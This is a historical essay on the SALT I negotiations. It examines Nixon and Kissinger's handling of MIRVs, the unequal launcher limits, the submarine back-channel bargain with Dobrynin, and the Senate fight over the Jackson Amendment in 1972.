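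### Nixon decides to keep MIRVs

At a National Security Council meeting in June 1969, Nixon dismissed Stop Where We Are as a "propaganda point, a gimmick", and said neither side would negotiate on that basis. He was less certain about MIRVs, and asked Wheeler why the United States should not stop testing them for a year. Wheeler said this would bother him, because the American tests had not yet gone far enough and the Soviet tests might have. Defense Secretary Laird thought a ban might affect the two countries about equally.

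A week after the Review Group discussed the plan, Laird rejected it as a package in *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Laird to the President’s Assistant*. He saw some use in a moratorium on MIRV testing during the talks, because it would restrain Soviet tests and keep a permanent ban possible. Kieninger presents Laird as acknowledging that a ban was in the American interest, but in the memorandum Laird is more guarded and explicitly leaves that decision for later. By September he opposed a ban, arguing that the United States could not monitor Soviet missile defences.

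Congress also put pressure on the White House. In April 1969 Senator Edward Brooke, a Massachusetts Republican, wrote to Nixon urging an immediate moratorium on MIRV testing. Kissinger advised against it because it would limit the President's options. By that summer 113 members of the House had sponsored or cosponsored resolutions for a mutual freeze on testing and deployment. The House subcommittee supported the aim but advised against passing a resolution because it preferred to leave the matter to SALT. The Senate voted 72 to 6 for a Brooke resolution that called for an immediate suspension of the deployment of offensive and defensive weapons. The vote did not stop the MIRV programme, but it made it politically difficult for the White House to go to the talks without a proposal on MIRVs.

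Nixon did not let Smith present the Stop Where We Are proposal to the Soviet delegation. In July he told Smith to explore Soviet intentions without revealing the full range of American proposals. In October he told Kissinger by telephone that MIRVs were the only issue "we really want to hold the line on." When the preliminary talks opened in Helsinki the next month, the American delegation had no authority to raise MIRVs or ask for Soviet views on them. The Soviet delegation didn't raise them either. Smith thought it might have been waiting for Congress and public opinion to force the Americans to raise them.

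### The April 1970 offers

Negotiations were due to begin in Vienna in April 1970, but the administration still had no agreed position. Kissinger asked Garthoff to prepare four options, and Garthoff produced an 82-page paper in three days. Option A allowed MIRVs and nationwide missile defences, as the Joint Chiefs wanted. Option B also allowed MIRVs but limited defences to the two capitals. Option C, favoured by the State Department and Smith's agency, banned MIRVs and either banned defences or limited them to the capitals. The Pentagon's Option D allowed MIRVs, reduced offensive weapons and limited defences to the capitals.

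The National Security Council discussed the options on 8 April. Kissinger later compared the meeting to a Kabuki play, with each department using the same facts to reach a different conclusion. Nixon made no decision at the meeting, on Kissinger's advice. Three days later Nixon told the delegation that he favoured Option D, but Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, objected that the Soviet Union would never give up so many newly built missiles. According to Kieninger, Nixon grew bored and left the choice to Kissinger.

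Kieninger writes that Kissinger chose Option B, which permitted MIRVs. This is hard to reconcile with Kieninger's description of the American offer, which included a ban on them. The ban resembles Option C with an added demand for inspection. The offer also resembles Option D in that it included a freeze at 1,710 missile launchers, followed by cuts of 100 a year for seven years that would have left each country with 1,010.

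The two governments' proposals on MIRVs were almost mirror images:

| Activity | American proposal | Soviet proposal | Could the other country check a ban from outside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight testing | Ban | Allow | Yes, with some loopholes |
| Production | Allow | Ban | No |
| Deployment | Ban | Ban | No |
| On-site inspection | Required | None | |

The American proposal would have stopped flight tests when the United States had nearly finished testing its MIRVs and the Soviet Union had not yet demonstrated one. The United States could have continued to build MIRVs and store them for use if the agreement collapsed. The Soviet Union could also have built MIRVs, but it could not have flight-tested them.

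The Soviet proposal would have let Soviet engineers catch up through testing while the United States stopped producing a nearly finished weapon. The United States could not have confirmed that Soviet factories had stopped too. The two proposals had only a ban on deployment in common, and deployment was the activity that both countries' satellites were least able to check.

### Was the American offer meant to fail?

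Kieninger argues that Nixon and Kissinger designed the offer to satisfy Congress while ensuring that Moscow would refuse it. In his account, they added inspection for this purpose, and Kissinger left production out of the ban to make refusal certain. He cites no document in which either man states this intention, and he draws heavily on the memoirs of Smith and Garthoff, who had wanted a ban and lost the argument.

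But there is good evidence of what the White House wanted and expected. Nixon had already decided not to give way on MIRVs, and Soviet opposition to inspection was well known. At the July 1969 meeting John McCloy, a veteran adviser on disarmament, recalled that earlier administrations had pressed for inspection even though the Atomic Energy Commission and many members of Congress were reluctant to allow it at home. Because the Soviet Union always refused, he said, the United States "picked up some kudos without having to be put on the spot."

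At the same meeting, Kissinger asked whether anyone saw merit in making proposals designed to be unacceptable. He warned that if Washington offered something it could not itself accept, disarmament groups and some senators would put heavy pressure on it. A ban that depended on inspection carried much less of this risk, since Moscow would almost certainly be the one to refuse.

The Pentagon also had reasons to protect the MIRV programme. MIRVs were supposed to defeat missile defences. In July 1970 David Packard, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, told Kissinger that MIRVs would be easier to justify in Congress if the Soviet Union kept a missile defence around Moscow.

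The White House said it had offered a ban and the Soviet Union had rejected it. The United States also had long-standing reasons to demand inspection. The Joint Chiefs had demanded it since 1967, and R. Jack Smith said in July 1969 that everyone agreed the United States could not verify a deployment ban by its own means. Allison said he personally would accept equally intrusive inspection on American soil. Even Gerard Smith wanted to try for inspection, although he would have dropped the demand if the rest of the agreement was good enough.

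This is a sound argument for inspecting a deployment ban but a weaker one for inspecting a test ban. Kissinger had asked in July 1969 whether a test ban needed inspectors. A government that wanted an agreement could have offered one without them and negotiated over the loopholes. Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016) calls the verification concerns "hardly decisive". It also doubts that domestic politics was the main reason for keeping MIRVs, since Nixon was willing to offend hawks by opening relations with China and giving up nationwide missile defences. The documents suggest that Nixon and the Joint Chiefs simply wanted the weapon.

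It is unclear whether the Soviet Union would have accepted a better offer. It had rejected an American freeze in 1964, when it was far behind in missiles, and the House subcommittee warned in 1969 that it might not want a MIRV freeze. In Vienna it chose to leave testing unrestricted, as a country that still hoped to develop MIRVs would. The evidence that it would have accepted is thin. Gerard Smith had heard that lower-level Soviet officials were saying a test ban could come quickly, but he dismissed this as probably "irresponsible chit-chat". Helmut Sonnenfeldt of Kissinger's staff reported in December 1969 that most observers thought the Soviet Union wanted to ban missile defences altogether, which would logically lead to a ban on MIRVs. Kieninger concedes that nobody knows whether Moscow would have accepted Stop Where We Are.

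The White House probably expected its offer to fail and was content with that. But by April 1970, even a sincerely offered test ban would have left the Soviet Union at a permanent disadvantage, because the United States had nearly finished its tests. A ban had a better chance in 1968 and early 1969, when the United States had flown only a few tests and could have stopped with less of a lead. Neither Johnson nor Nixon proposed one then, and it is unclear whether the Soviet Union would have agreed.

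Smith kept trying in Vienna. On 20 May 1970 he asked for new instructions that would let him explore Soviet reactions to changes in the American position, according to the Office of the Historian's *Round Two at Vienna, April 18–August 13, 1970*. The first Minuteman IIIs entered service the next month.

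## Why did the White House accept more Soviet launchers than American ones?

Around the time of the Moscow summit, Kissinger's office made its case for the agreement in a secret seven-page document, the *Special SALT Briefing Notes*. The staff expected critics to complain that the Soviet Union could catch up in MIRVs while the United States could not catch up in launchers. They wanted officials to compare the agreement with having no agreement, rather than with an ideal one. Without an agreement, they argued, the Soviet Union would keep adding missiles and the United States would not.

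Kissinger defended the agreement before members of Congress on 15 June 1972. The Nixon Foundation records that Nixon opened the briefing by telling them that neither side had won or lost, and that a loser would have a reason to break the agreement. But Kissinger's staff wrote privately that the United States was stopping at least part of the Soviet programs "while we continue our own programs."

### No American launchers before 1978

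The United States gave up little by accepting the freeze because it had no plans for more launchers. It had stopped at 1,054 ICBMs and did not intend to build more. Its next missile submarine, then called ULMS and later Trident, was due in the 1980s, and even the fastest programme could not deliver it before 1978 or 1979. The staff concluded that the United States could not race the Soviet Union in missile numbers until 1978, after the five-year agreement had expired.

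Marshall Wright, a State Department official who dealt with Congress, thought this argument would persuade only the most sophisticated 5 percent of Americans. Kieninger quotes his memorandum to Haig of 25 May, the day before the signing. Wright predicted that the other 95 percent would ask why the country had no programme if it needed one.

The United States installed about 350 Minuteman IIIs between mid-1970 and mid-1973, more than 100 a year, but put them all in existing silos. New submarines would have taken until 1978. The government could have built new silos sooner but had chosen not to, partly because of money. Kissinger later recalled, in Time's *The Detente Dilemma*, that the Defense Department came to support SALT because congressional budget cuts were opening a gap between Soviet and American forces, and a ceiling might close it.

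The staff also gave inconsistent dates for the new submarine. To show that the United States could not compete in an arms race, they said it would be ready in 1978 at the earliest. But they also argued that Moscow would have reason to negotiate again because the submarine would be ready when the agreement ended in 1977.

They had better grounds for saying that the agreement left American programmes alone. Minuteman III would raise the number of warheads on the Minuteman force from about 1,100 to 2,100. The Air Force could continue developing the B-1 bomber. A new submarine missile with a range of 4,000 nautical miles would let submarines patrol some 35 million square miles of ocean instead of 4 million. But the Soviet Union was just as free to develop MIRVs, so the agreement limited the Soviet lead in launchers but did not protect the American lead in warheads.

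### The Soviet force without an agreement

The value of the freeze depends on what the Soviet Union would have built without it. Kissinger's staff estimated that it was building eight or nine missile submarines a year, enough to have 80 to 85 modern boats within five years. At 16 missiles each, 80 boats would carry 1,280. The staff wrote only that the boats would carry more than 1,000 missiles, which would also be true if later boats carried fewer than 16.

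They gave no annual rate for ICBMs. The projection below assumes 200 a year, which is probably high, because the Soviets averaged about 150 a year over a decade of heavy building to reach the 1,527 operational ICBM launchers the CIA counted in October 1972. The two projections with continued ICBM construction start from that count and run for five years. The American total stays at 1,710 throughout.

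| Soviet launchers in 1977 | ICBMs | SLBMs | Total | Per 100 American launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under the agreement, at the SLBM ceiling | 1,408 | 950 | 2,358 | 138 |
| No agreement: 200 ICBMs and 8 submarines a year | 2,527 | 1,280 | 3,807 | 223 |
| No agreement: 100 ICBMs and 8 submarines a year | 2,027 | 1,280 | 3,307 | 193 |
| No agreement: ICBMs stop at 1,618, submarines continue | 1,618 | 1,280 | 2,898 | 169 |
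| No agreement: ICBMs stop at 1,618, SLBMs at 950 | 1,618 | 950 | 2,568 | 150 |

At the highest rates, the Soviet Union would have had 3,807 launchers, 1,449 more than the agreement allowed and more than twice as many as the United States. This would also have made the American warhead lead much easier to overcome, because the Soviet Union would have needed an average of only about one and a half warheads per launcher to match Haig's 5,900, instead of two and a half under the agreement.

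The staff also claimed that continued Soviet building could seriously threaten the United States even without MIRVs. This is plausible only for the SS-9, the one Soviet missile that Moorer thought could destroy silos. The Soviet Union had 313 heavy launchers and would have needed another 741 to aim one missile at every American silo. If all 200 new ICBMs a year had been SS-9s, it would have had enough in less than four years. It had never built SS-9s nearly that fast, but the ban on new heavy launchers ruled that out.

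The Soviet Union may not have been planning to build more ICBMs, which weakens this argument. Kissinger's staff conceded that "perhaps the Soviets did not intend to go above present numbers," but added that the Soviets now could not do so for five years without breaking the agreement. If Moscow was about to stop anyway, the ICBM freeze protected the United States against a Soviet change of mind.

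Some evidence suggests that the Soviet building programme was about to stop. Of the 1,618 permitted launchers, only 91 were still unfinished in October 1972, less than six months' work at 200 a year. A programme running at full speed should have had many more silos under construction, because the ban on new ones had applied only since July. Kissinger told reporters in June 1973 that the agreement had frozen forces at levels foreseeable over its term, according to a briefing transcript kept by CVCE (2003), a European history archive. His description fits the bottom rows of the table better than the top ones.

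Submarines were different, because Soviet yards were still building them. If ICBM construction was ending but submarine construction was not, the agreement kept the Soviet total about 540 launchers lower than it would have been. If the yards would have stopped at the ceiling anyway, the difference was 210, all old launchers that the Soviet Union would have had to scrap. Either reduction was worth having, since the freeze required the United States to give up almost nothing, but both are far below 1,449.

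### Was five years short?

The White House could present the unequal numbers as temporary, since the agreement would last only five years. But the Soviet Union had first proposed a term of 18 months, according to the Office of the Historian's *Paper Prepared by the National Security Council Staff*, and a longer freeze served American interests. An 18-month freeze would have ended in late 1973 or early 1974, well before the United States had a new submarine, and the Soviet Union could then have resumed building launchers while the Americans waited.

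But Soviet engineers also had the extra time to develop MIRVs for the launchers their country was allowed to keep. Kissinger's staff noted that the United States could add warheads too, or withdraw if the Soviet force became threatening. After withdrawing, the United States would still have to build any launchers it wanted to add.

### Paying with missile defence

Nixon and Kissinger's main bargaining chip for limiting Soviet offensive missiles was Safeguard, a missile defence system planned for up to 12 sites. Congress was reluctant to pay for it. In August 1969 the Senate split evenly on the funding, and Vice President Spiro Agnew cast the deciding vote (Burr, 2001, *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*).

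The White House had to hide how weak its position was. In April 1970 Laird and Sonnenfeldt worried that news of Soviet interest in a minimal defence, limited to the two capitals, would leak and weaken support for Safeguard in Congress. Early in 1971 Nixon asked senators not to undercut him in the talks by opposing the system, and he was determined to stop stories that his administration doubted Safeguard's value. Yet according to Burr, Kissinger privately admitted having "no military rationale" for the sites meant to protect ICBMs.

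By 1972 the staff believed that Congress would never fund the full ABM system. Later events support this view, since Congress refused to pay even for the Washington site that the ABM Treaty allowed and soon closed the one in North Dakota. Nixon was therefore trading away a defence that he probably could not have built, and the offer was losing value every year. This gave him a good reason to settle before Congress denied the funding and the Soviet Union got the same result without a deal.

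### If both sides could retaliate

In the June briefing Kissinger also argued that the exact balance mattered less than it once had. Each country could destroy the other whatever the other did, so more weapons no longer brought a matching increase in "usable political strength." He said the danger was that one side might seek a decisive advantage, either through weapons that rewarded striking first or through defences that weakened the other side's retaliation.

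The ABM Treaty largely removed the threat of Soviet defences stopping American missiles, since a single Poseidon submarine carried more warheads than the 100 interceptors allowed around Moscow. The 648 extra Soviet launchers also could not stop a submarine at sea from firing.

But in May 1969 Kissinger had told Nixon that a ban on missile defences was probably not in the American interest, because it would help the Soviet Union retaliate after an American first strike. According to Burr, he suspected that a president's resolve in a crisis would depend partly on how much damage the Soviet Union could do in return. He may have changed his mind over the next three years, or he may have given Congress the argument it was most likely to accept.

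Kissinger also told the same audience that the United States had a significant advantage in technology and would keep its lead in warheads for the life of the agreement, even if the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs. This is in some tension with the argument from retaliation, because if extra Soviet launchers brought Moscow little political benefit, it is hard to see why extra American warheads should bring Washington much more.

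The two claims are compatible if numbers matter only when they threaten the other side's ability to retaliate. But by that standard, accurate MIRVs, which the agreement did not limit, were more dangerous than a few hundred extra single-warhead missiles.

### The submarine bargain

The White House had the most difficulty with submarines, partly because Kissinger had left them out of his original offer. He negotiated privately with Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, through what officials called the back channel. Garrity and Mahan's *Nixon and Arms Control* reconstructs the first stage using Nixon's secret tapes. On 9 January 1971 Kissinger proposed a treaty on missile defences together with a freeze on new ICBMs, and said the United States would make a proposal on submarine missiles later. Moscow accepted the outline by late April. The joint announcement of 20 May 1971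 did not settle whether the offensive limits would cover submarines.

Nixon and Kissinger concealed these talks from the secretaries of state and defence and from Smith, the chief negotiator. They distrusted the bureaucracy and feared that Rogers and Smith would get the credit for an agreement. Smith and Garthoff later argued that Kissinger had mishandled the submarine question by negotiating alone and leaving it open, which forced the United States to bargain to bring submarines back in. During the year's delay between the announcement and the summit, the Soviet Union could build eight or nine more submarines, with 128 to 144 launch tubes.

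Early in 1972 Dobrynin suggested three options to Kissinger. The two countries could leave submarines unlimited, limit their number, or set one ceiling for land and sea missiles combined and let each side choose the mix. Kissinger passed these on to Smith in a *Backchannel Message* and told him that nobody else had the information.

At the end of March, Smith reported that a Soviet delegate, Kishilov, had discussed the subject with Garthoff in Helsinki. Kissinger replied that the "Soviet interpretation" was wrong and that he wanted the delegations to settle the submarine question there, according to *Smith's Backchannel Re President's Press Conference and SLBMs* (1972). But he kept discussing it with Dobrynin. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records that on 6 April Dobrynin told him Moscow had studied the matter and found it very difficult to include submarines.

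Kissinger went secretly to Moscow later that month. By early May the American delegation was working out the base level from a Soviet ceiling of 950 launchers. According to a message in the State Department records, the Soviet Union had an estimated 209 old ICBM launchers. If it scrapped them all to make room for new submarine missiles, it could reach 950 from a base of 741, which the Americans rounded to 740. They estimated that the Soviet Union already had or was building between 708 and 752 launchers, including those on older submarines. The message described 740 as "a relatively safe arbitrary figure" towards the high end of that range.

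Congress also affected the terms. In a *Backchannel Message* from Salzburg on 21 May 1972, Kissinger told Smith that he was rejecting the Soviet figure of 48 modern submarines for "Congressional reasons" and that the Soviet Union had to retire some older boats to reach 62.

The question of whether to limit submarines at all came up again at the summit. According to the State Department record of 25 May, Kissinger told the Soviet side that he had cabled Washington because Dobrynin had asked about dropping the submarine limits altogether. Dobrynin protested that it had been a private question. Smith had to advise on the older submarines from Helsinki at very short notice. In a message also preserved by the State Department, he told Kissinger that it was easier to list conditions than to write "an agreement that could be explained logically".

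A later State Department history, now in the Reagan Library, described the summit's results in a heading as "Substantial Achievement Marred by Considerable Confusion." The back-channel records are uneven. According to the National Security Archive, Dobrynin wrote the only account of some of the discussions in April and May 1972.

Smith and Garthoff were right to criticize Kissinger's method. He asked the delegation to settle a question while withholding much of what he was discussing with the Soviet ambassador, and then needed its help at the last moment. The terms were not very strict either. The ceiling of 62 modern submarines left the Soviets room for about 20 more, since they had 41 to 43 by the American count. At eight or nine a year, they would not reach the limit until the second half of 1974.

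It is less clear that the delegation would have done better. The formal talks had stagnated in the winter of 1970–71, and the private channel produced the compromise that revived them. The Soviet Union would have preferred no submarine limit, which would have been worse for the United States than a loose ceiling with a rule for scrapping old launchers. There is no evidence that Moscow would have accepted a much lower ceiling.

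### Strategy, constraint or gamble?

Historians disagree about what the White House was trying to achieve. In *The Forgotten Side of Arms Control* (2018), Maurer argues that American leaders used negotiations to gain military and technological advantages over the Soviet Union. His later book on SALT attributes this aim to Nixon, Kissinger and Laird, who wanted to steer nuclear competition towards areas where the United States was strong.

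There is good evidence that the White House accepted more Soviet launchers because it was relying on the American lead in technology. In August 1971 Nixon told Laird and the Joint Chiefs that "we are not gonna freeze ourselves." Kissinger told Congress that the agreement had confined competition to technology, where he believed the United States had the advantage. He was defending a finished agreement by then, but he had also protected MIRVs throughout the talks. Nixon's part in any such strategy is more doubtful. On 6 May 1972, less than three weeks before the signing, he told Kissinger that he "couldn't care less" about SALT.

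James Cameron's *The Double Game* gives more weight to domestic politics. It argues that Nixon wanted nuclear superiority but had to accept parity because Congress and the public would not support the forces superiority required. Nixon did miss that superiority, recalling in 1972 that the United States had held a ten-to-one advantage during the Cuban missile crisis and that "it is not that way now." Congressional resistance explains why he gave up a large missile defence, and budget pressure helps explain why he had no new launchers to offer. But congressional resistance cannot explain why he kept MIRVs, since the Senate had backed Brooke's call to suspend deployments.

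Maurer and Cameron are therefore persuasive about different parts of the bargain. Congress limited what Nixon could build, and within those limits he and Kissinger protected multiple warheads, where the United States was ahead.

Kieninger accepts that they wanted an advantage and that money was short, but he considers their choice a self-defeating gamble. He thinks they underestimated how quickly the Soviet Union would develop MIRVs and so gave it a chance to overtake the United States. He also compares the agreement with one that would have banned MIRVs, whereas Kissinger's staff compared it with having no agreement. The agreement looks much better by the staff's comparison, which was also more realistic in May 1972 because the United States had already deployed MIRVs and the attempt to ban them had failed two years earlier.

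Kieninger's criticism is stronger when applied to the decisions of 1969 and 1970, when a ban on MIRVs might still have been possible. It also covers a longer period than Kissinger discussed with Congress. He promised that the American lead in warheads would last until 1977, but the Soviet Union could keep its additional launchers after that and continue fitting them with MIRVs.

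## What did Senator Jackson and Congress object to?

Kissinger's staff wanted senators to compare the Soviet limit in the Interim Agreement with the force the Soviet Union might have built without it, but Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington State who supported large defence budgets, compared that limit with the American one. He was willing to let the agreement stand for five years, but he did not want a later treaty to repeat its terms. In September 1972 Congress attached his demand to its approval of the agreement.

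Critics also disputed the staff's choice of baseline. An analysis in the archive of the National Institute for Public Policy (2022) says that comparing the agreement with no agreement "purposely ignores" the forces that existed when SALT began. In November 1969 the United States still had more missiles in service than the Soviet Union. But the talks did not cause the United States to lose this lead, since it had stopped adding launchers before they opened.

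### Numbers against technology

Jackson questioned the administration's witnesses for over a month in the Senate Armed Services Committee. The witnesses told Congress that American leads in multiple warheads, bombers, overseas bases and general technology protected the country. Jackson answered, according to a press article reprinted in the Congressional Record (1972), that "you cannot freeze technology" and that in a permanent treaty "technology cannot substitute for numbers."

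The *Special SALT Briefing Notes* had predicted this complaint. The agreement allowed the Soviet Union to catch up in warheads but barred the United States from adding launchers, so critics would say that it "ratifies not parity but Soviet superiority."

William Schneider, an aide to Senator James Buckley of New York, argued in *The Aftermath of SALT* in November 1972 that the Soviet advantage in throw-weight made the problem worse. He wrote that the SS-9 had five times the payload of a Minuteman III, and that a new missile with eight times the payload could replace it. He calculated that the Soviet ICBM force could lift 35,000 warheads of the Poseidon type. At about 22 warheads for each of 1,618 launchers, this figure is a theoretical maximum rather than a forecast.

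Schneider also claimed that the heavy Soviet missiles alone had three times the payload of the entire American force. The Soviet advantage in payload was real, but by his own ratio it was smaller than that. If each heavy missile could lift five times as much as a Minuteman III, 313 of them could lift as much as 1,565 Minuteman IIIs. That would be three times the American total only if the whole American force could lift just as much as 522 Minuteman IIIs, and the Air Force was installing 550 of them.

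On payload, the administration argued in a message in the State Department records that the agreement had stopped the deployment of SS-9s, that the limit on silo size would constrain the successor to the lighter SS-11, and that no American programme would have improved payloads within five years. It added that Jackson had no programme of his own with any chance of passing Congress. This was a good defence of a five-year agreement, but it did not answer his objection to making the same terms permanent.

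The limit on silo size also embarrassed the administration at the hearings. Schneider reports that the Secretary of Defense and the head of the SALT delegation disagreed about whether a silo's volume could grow by 15 percent or by 52 percent. Both figures can come from the same rule, which allowed an increase of up to 15 percent in a silo's dimensions. A silo made 15 percent deeper gains 15 percent in volume, while one made 15 percent deeper and 15 percent wider gains 52 percent (1.15 × 1.15 × 1.15 ≈ 1.52). The difference mattered because a larger silo could hold a missile with a larger payload.

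### What the amendment asked for

The Interim Agreement was an executive agreement rather than a treaty, and both houses considered a joint resolution approving it. Jackson offered his own version on 3 August, the day the Senate approved the ABM Treaty. Its central clause "urges and requests" the President to seek a future treaty under which American "levels of intercontinental strategic forces" would not be "inferior to the limits provided for the Soviet Union."

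Schneider lists two other provisions. One warned that going five years without a permanent agreement could put the country's "supreme national interests" at risk, which was the ground for withdrawing from the existing agreement. The other committed Congress to vigorous military research and development. According to a New York Times report quoted in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Jackson's stronger first version would have treated Soviet steps that endangered American forces as grounds for abrogating the agreement, even if the agreement permitted those steps. He later dropped a proposal of this kind.

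The equality clause became part of a law, but it was only a request. It did not change the Interim Agreement or bind the Soviet Union, and Nixon could still negotiate and sign a treaty with unequal limits. The request mattered mainly because the Senate could reject such a treaty, which would need the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. If all 100 voted, 34 could defeat it, and 56 had voted for Jackson's amendment. Schneider concluded that the Senate had enough votes to stop a permanent agreement as unfavourable as the interim one.

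Jackson said that "intercontinental" forces meant ICBMs, SLBMs and long-range bombers. But the clause did not specify whether to measure their "levels" in launchers, warheads or throw-weight. Schneider took the clause to require equality in whatever a permanent agreement limited. The table applies the possible measures to the 1972 forces, using the launcher and bomber totals given earlier, Haig's warhead figures and Schneider's payload ratio.

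| Measure | United States | Soviet Union | United States inferior? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM and SLBM launchers | 1,710 | 2,358 | Yes |
| Those launchers plus heavy bombers | 2,160 | 2,548 | Yes |
| Missile warheads | 5,900 | 3,700 | No |
| ICBM payload (ratio) | 1 | 5 | Yes |

The clause in Jackson's amendment ruled out a lower limit for the United States but not for the Soviet Union. A treaty could satisfy it by allowing both countries the same number of launchers without limiting warheads or throw-weight. The Soviet Union could then keep its 313 heavy launchers and fill them with MIRVed missiles. The amendment therefore might not remedy the Soviet advantage in throw-weight that made those launchers so worrying.

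The final law, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 92-448* (1972), included Jackson's demand but opened by endorsing parts of a declaration that Nixon and Brezhnev had signed in Moscow on 29 May. In that declaration, both governments agreed that efforts to gain "unilateral advantage" were inconsistent with peaceful relations.

### The votes

The House approved the agreement in August without Jackson's language. In the Senate, the dispute over his amendment held up a deal to limit debate, according to remarks by Republican leader Hugh Scott in the Ford Presidential Library. By 14 September the Senate was under cloture, which limited each senator to one hour of speaking, and it voted on the main proposals that day.

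| Date in 1972 | Decision | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 August | Senate approves the ABM Treaty | 88–2 |
| 18 August | House approves the Interim Agreement | 330–7 |
| 14 September | Senate rejects Fulbright's alternative to the Jackson Amendment | 38–48 |
| 14 September | Senate adopts the Jackson Amendment | 56–35 |
| 14 September | Senate approves the Interim Agreement, as amended | 88–2 |
| 25 September | House accepts the Senate's version | 308–4 |
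| 30 September | Nixon signs the resolution | |

*92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 824*, from the Voteview database of congressional roll calls, gives the count on the amendment. Voteview also records the Senate's final vote, which had the same tally as the vote on the ABM Treaty, and its entries for 18 August and 25 September give the two House tallies. Almost everyone in Congress accepted the unequal limits for five years, but a much narrower majority of the Senate asked for equality afterwards.

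### Should American aircraft abroad count?

J. William Fulbright of Arkansas, chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, led the opposition. His alternative called for a future agreement based on "overall equality, parity, and sufficiency." He and his allies said they wanted equality too, but across all the weapons that either country could use against the other.

They drew their evidence from the administration. According to the Congressional Record for 14 September, John Sherman Cooper, a Kentucky Republican, read out Kissinger's statement of 15 June that the two countries had roughly the same number of launchers if bombers and other relevant systems were counted. Kissinger had also said that, because of geography and bases, the Soviet Union needed three submarines to keep as many on station as the United States could with two. The agreement allowed the Soviet Union 62 modern submarines,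 which by that ratio were equivalent to about 41 American ones, and allowed the United States 44.

Kissinger's claim about launchers is harder to support. Adding heavy bombers to the missile launchers still leaves the United States 388 behind. He could close the gap only by counting several hundred forward-based aircraft, which Jackson's definition excluded.

Stuart Symington of Missouri, a former Secretary of the Air Force, therefore proposed deleting the word "intercontinental" from Jackson's amendment. He said that American fighters could reach Moscow with one refuelling at most, and that the United States had 14 first-line aircraft carriers able to strike the Soviet Union from many directions. He asked why the country was spending billions of dollars on these aircraft if they did not add to deterrence. Symington and Jacob Javits, a New York Republican, were prepared to vote for the amendment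 if the word was removed, though Javits also wanted another small change.

Jackson replied that only "perhaps a few tens" of the aircraft in Europe could survive a Soviet attack and then hit targets in the Soviet Union. Symington counted almost 10,000 American nuclear weapons in foreign countries, but Jackson said most were mines, artillery shells and air-defence weapons. The aircraft were there mainly to fight a conventional war. Trading them away in a bilateral treaty would weaken NATO's defences without giving the allies a full part in the negotiation. Jackson wanted NATO and the Warsaw Pact to discuss the aircraft in talks that also covered Soviet medium-range missiles and bombers.

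Another of Jackson's objections to relying on bases abroad was that host governments could close them. The United States had recently lost its bases in France and Libya, and he considered those in Iceland and Greece uncertain. A treaty that allowed the Soviet Union more missiles in return for American bases would become dangerous if the bases closed. This resembles his argument about technology, since in both cases the United States would accept a lasting numerical limit in exchange for an advantage it might lose.

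Jackson discounted the aircraft abroad because a Soviet attack could destroy them. Symington asked whether Minuteman missiles should then count if SS-9s could destroy them. This was a weakness in Jackson's reasoning, because he could not consistently count every launcher at home but only the likely survivors abroad. His argument about the alliance, however, did not depend on how many aircraft would survive. Fulbright reminded the Senate that Britain had four missile submarines and France was deploying five, while no Soviet ally had strategic nuclear weapons of its own.

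Other opponents doubted that the comparison mattered. Frank Church of Idaho said that once each country could retaliate with enough force to destroy the other, nuclear superiority was an illusion. By this reasoning, the United States did not need to fear the Soviet lead in launchers, but its own lead in warheads was almost worthless as compensation.

Fulbright's supporters also objected that the amendment would restrict the negotiators too much. Alan Cranston of California expected American delegates to refuse to discuss some weapons and Soviet delegates to insist on discussing them all. Symington saw "no chance whatever" of a meaningful agreement if the word stayed in. The Senate kept it, but his prediction proved too strong, because in 1974 the Soviet Union accepted equal ceilings that excluded forward-based aircraft.

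### Why the White House went along

Over lunch at the Soviet Embassy in early August, Dobrynin complained to Kissinger about Jackson's resolution. He asked how Americans would feel if the Soviet Union attached its own reservations to an agreement that Nixon and Brezhnev had signed. Kissinger said the White House was neutral, but Dobrynin did not believe Senator Scott would have put his name to the resolution without White House support.

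In advice preserved by the Office of the Historian, Helmut Sonnenfeldt suggested on 4 August that Kissinger tell Dobrynin that "we did not put Jackson up to the resolution" and that the White House was trying to change its language so that it caused Moscow no problems. The administration did support a milder version, and both statements could be true if it already intended to. According to the article in the Congressional Record, the White House gave no sign of accepting Jackson's reasoning until the Foreign Relations Committee had sent the agreement to the full Senate without reservations. Schneider writes that the administration then supported the amendment.

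The administration supported the wording of Jackson's amendment, but Cooper told the Senate that it had explicitly rejected Jackson's interpretation. Nixon could therefore satisfy Jackson while leaving American negotiators some room on forward-based aircraft.

Nixon also took an interest in the amendment's passage through the House. On 18 September, four days after the Senate vote, he and Jackson discussed SALT, the leaders of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and "possible administration actions", according to the Nixon Presidential Materials Staff's *Tape Subject Log*. Another log shows that a minute after that conversation ended, he was discussing the amendment and the House with his aide William Timmons. The House accepted the Senate's version a week later. The logs list only topics, not what anyone proposed, but these conversations would be odd for a neutral president.

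Nixon had several reasons to help Jackson with the amendment. It required nothing until the next treaty, and Jackson had dropped the threat to abrogate this one. Nixon was running for re-election and needed defence supporters in Congress to fund Trident and the B-1. *Negotiating from Weakness, 1969–1975*, a chapter in a biography of Paul Nitze, argues that Nixon and Kissinger cared little about the details of an agreement and wanted one before the 1972 campaign. A public fight with Jackson would have forced them to explain, weeks before the election, why the United States should accept lower limits a second time.

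### A deficit that anyone could read

Marshall Wright had warned Haig before the signing that few Americans would accept the administration's defence of the launcher gap. Newspapers could print 1,618 Soviet ICBMs beside 1,054 American ones with little explanation, and senators on both sides used the same totals. Estimates of the American lead in warheads varied. Kissinger claimed two to one, while Haig's figures for Reagan, which covered only missiles, came to 1.6 to one. Hubert Humphrey of Minnesota told the Senate that the United States had 5,700 warheads, including those on bombers, and Symington cited a projection of 10,000 against 4,000 by 1977. The speakers had chosen different dates and weapons, and SALT I provided no official warhead count.

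Critics could simply read out the limits, while a senator defending the bargain had to explain what MIRVs were, why warheads mattered more than silos, and why the Soviet Union would not soon have MIRVs of its own. Javits complained that people accused his side of opposing parity when it wanted parity across all weapons. Schneider, from the other side, wrote that Congress would not accept "complex theories of how parity exists" that relied on weapons outside the agreement.

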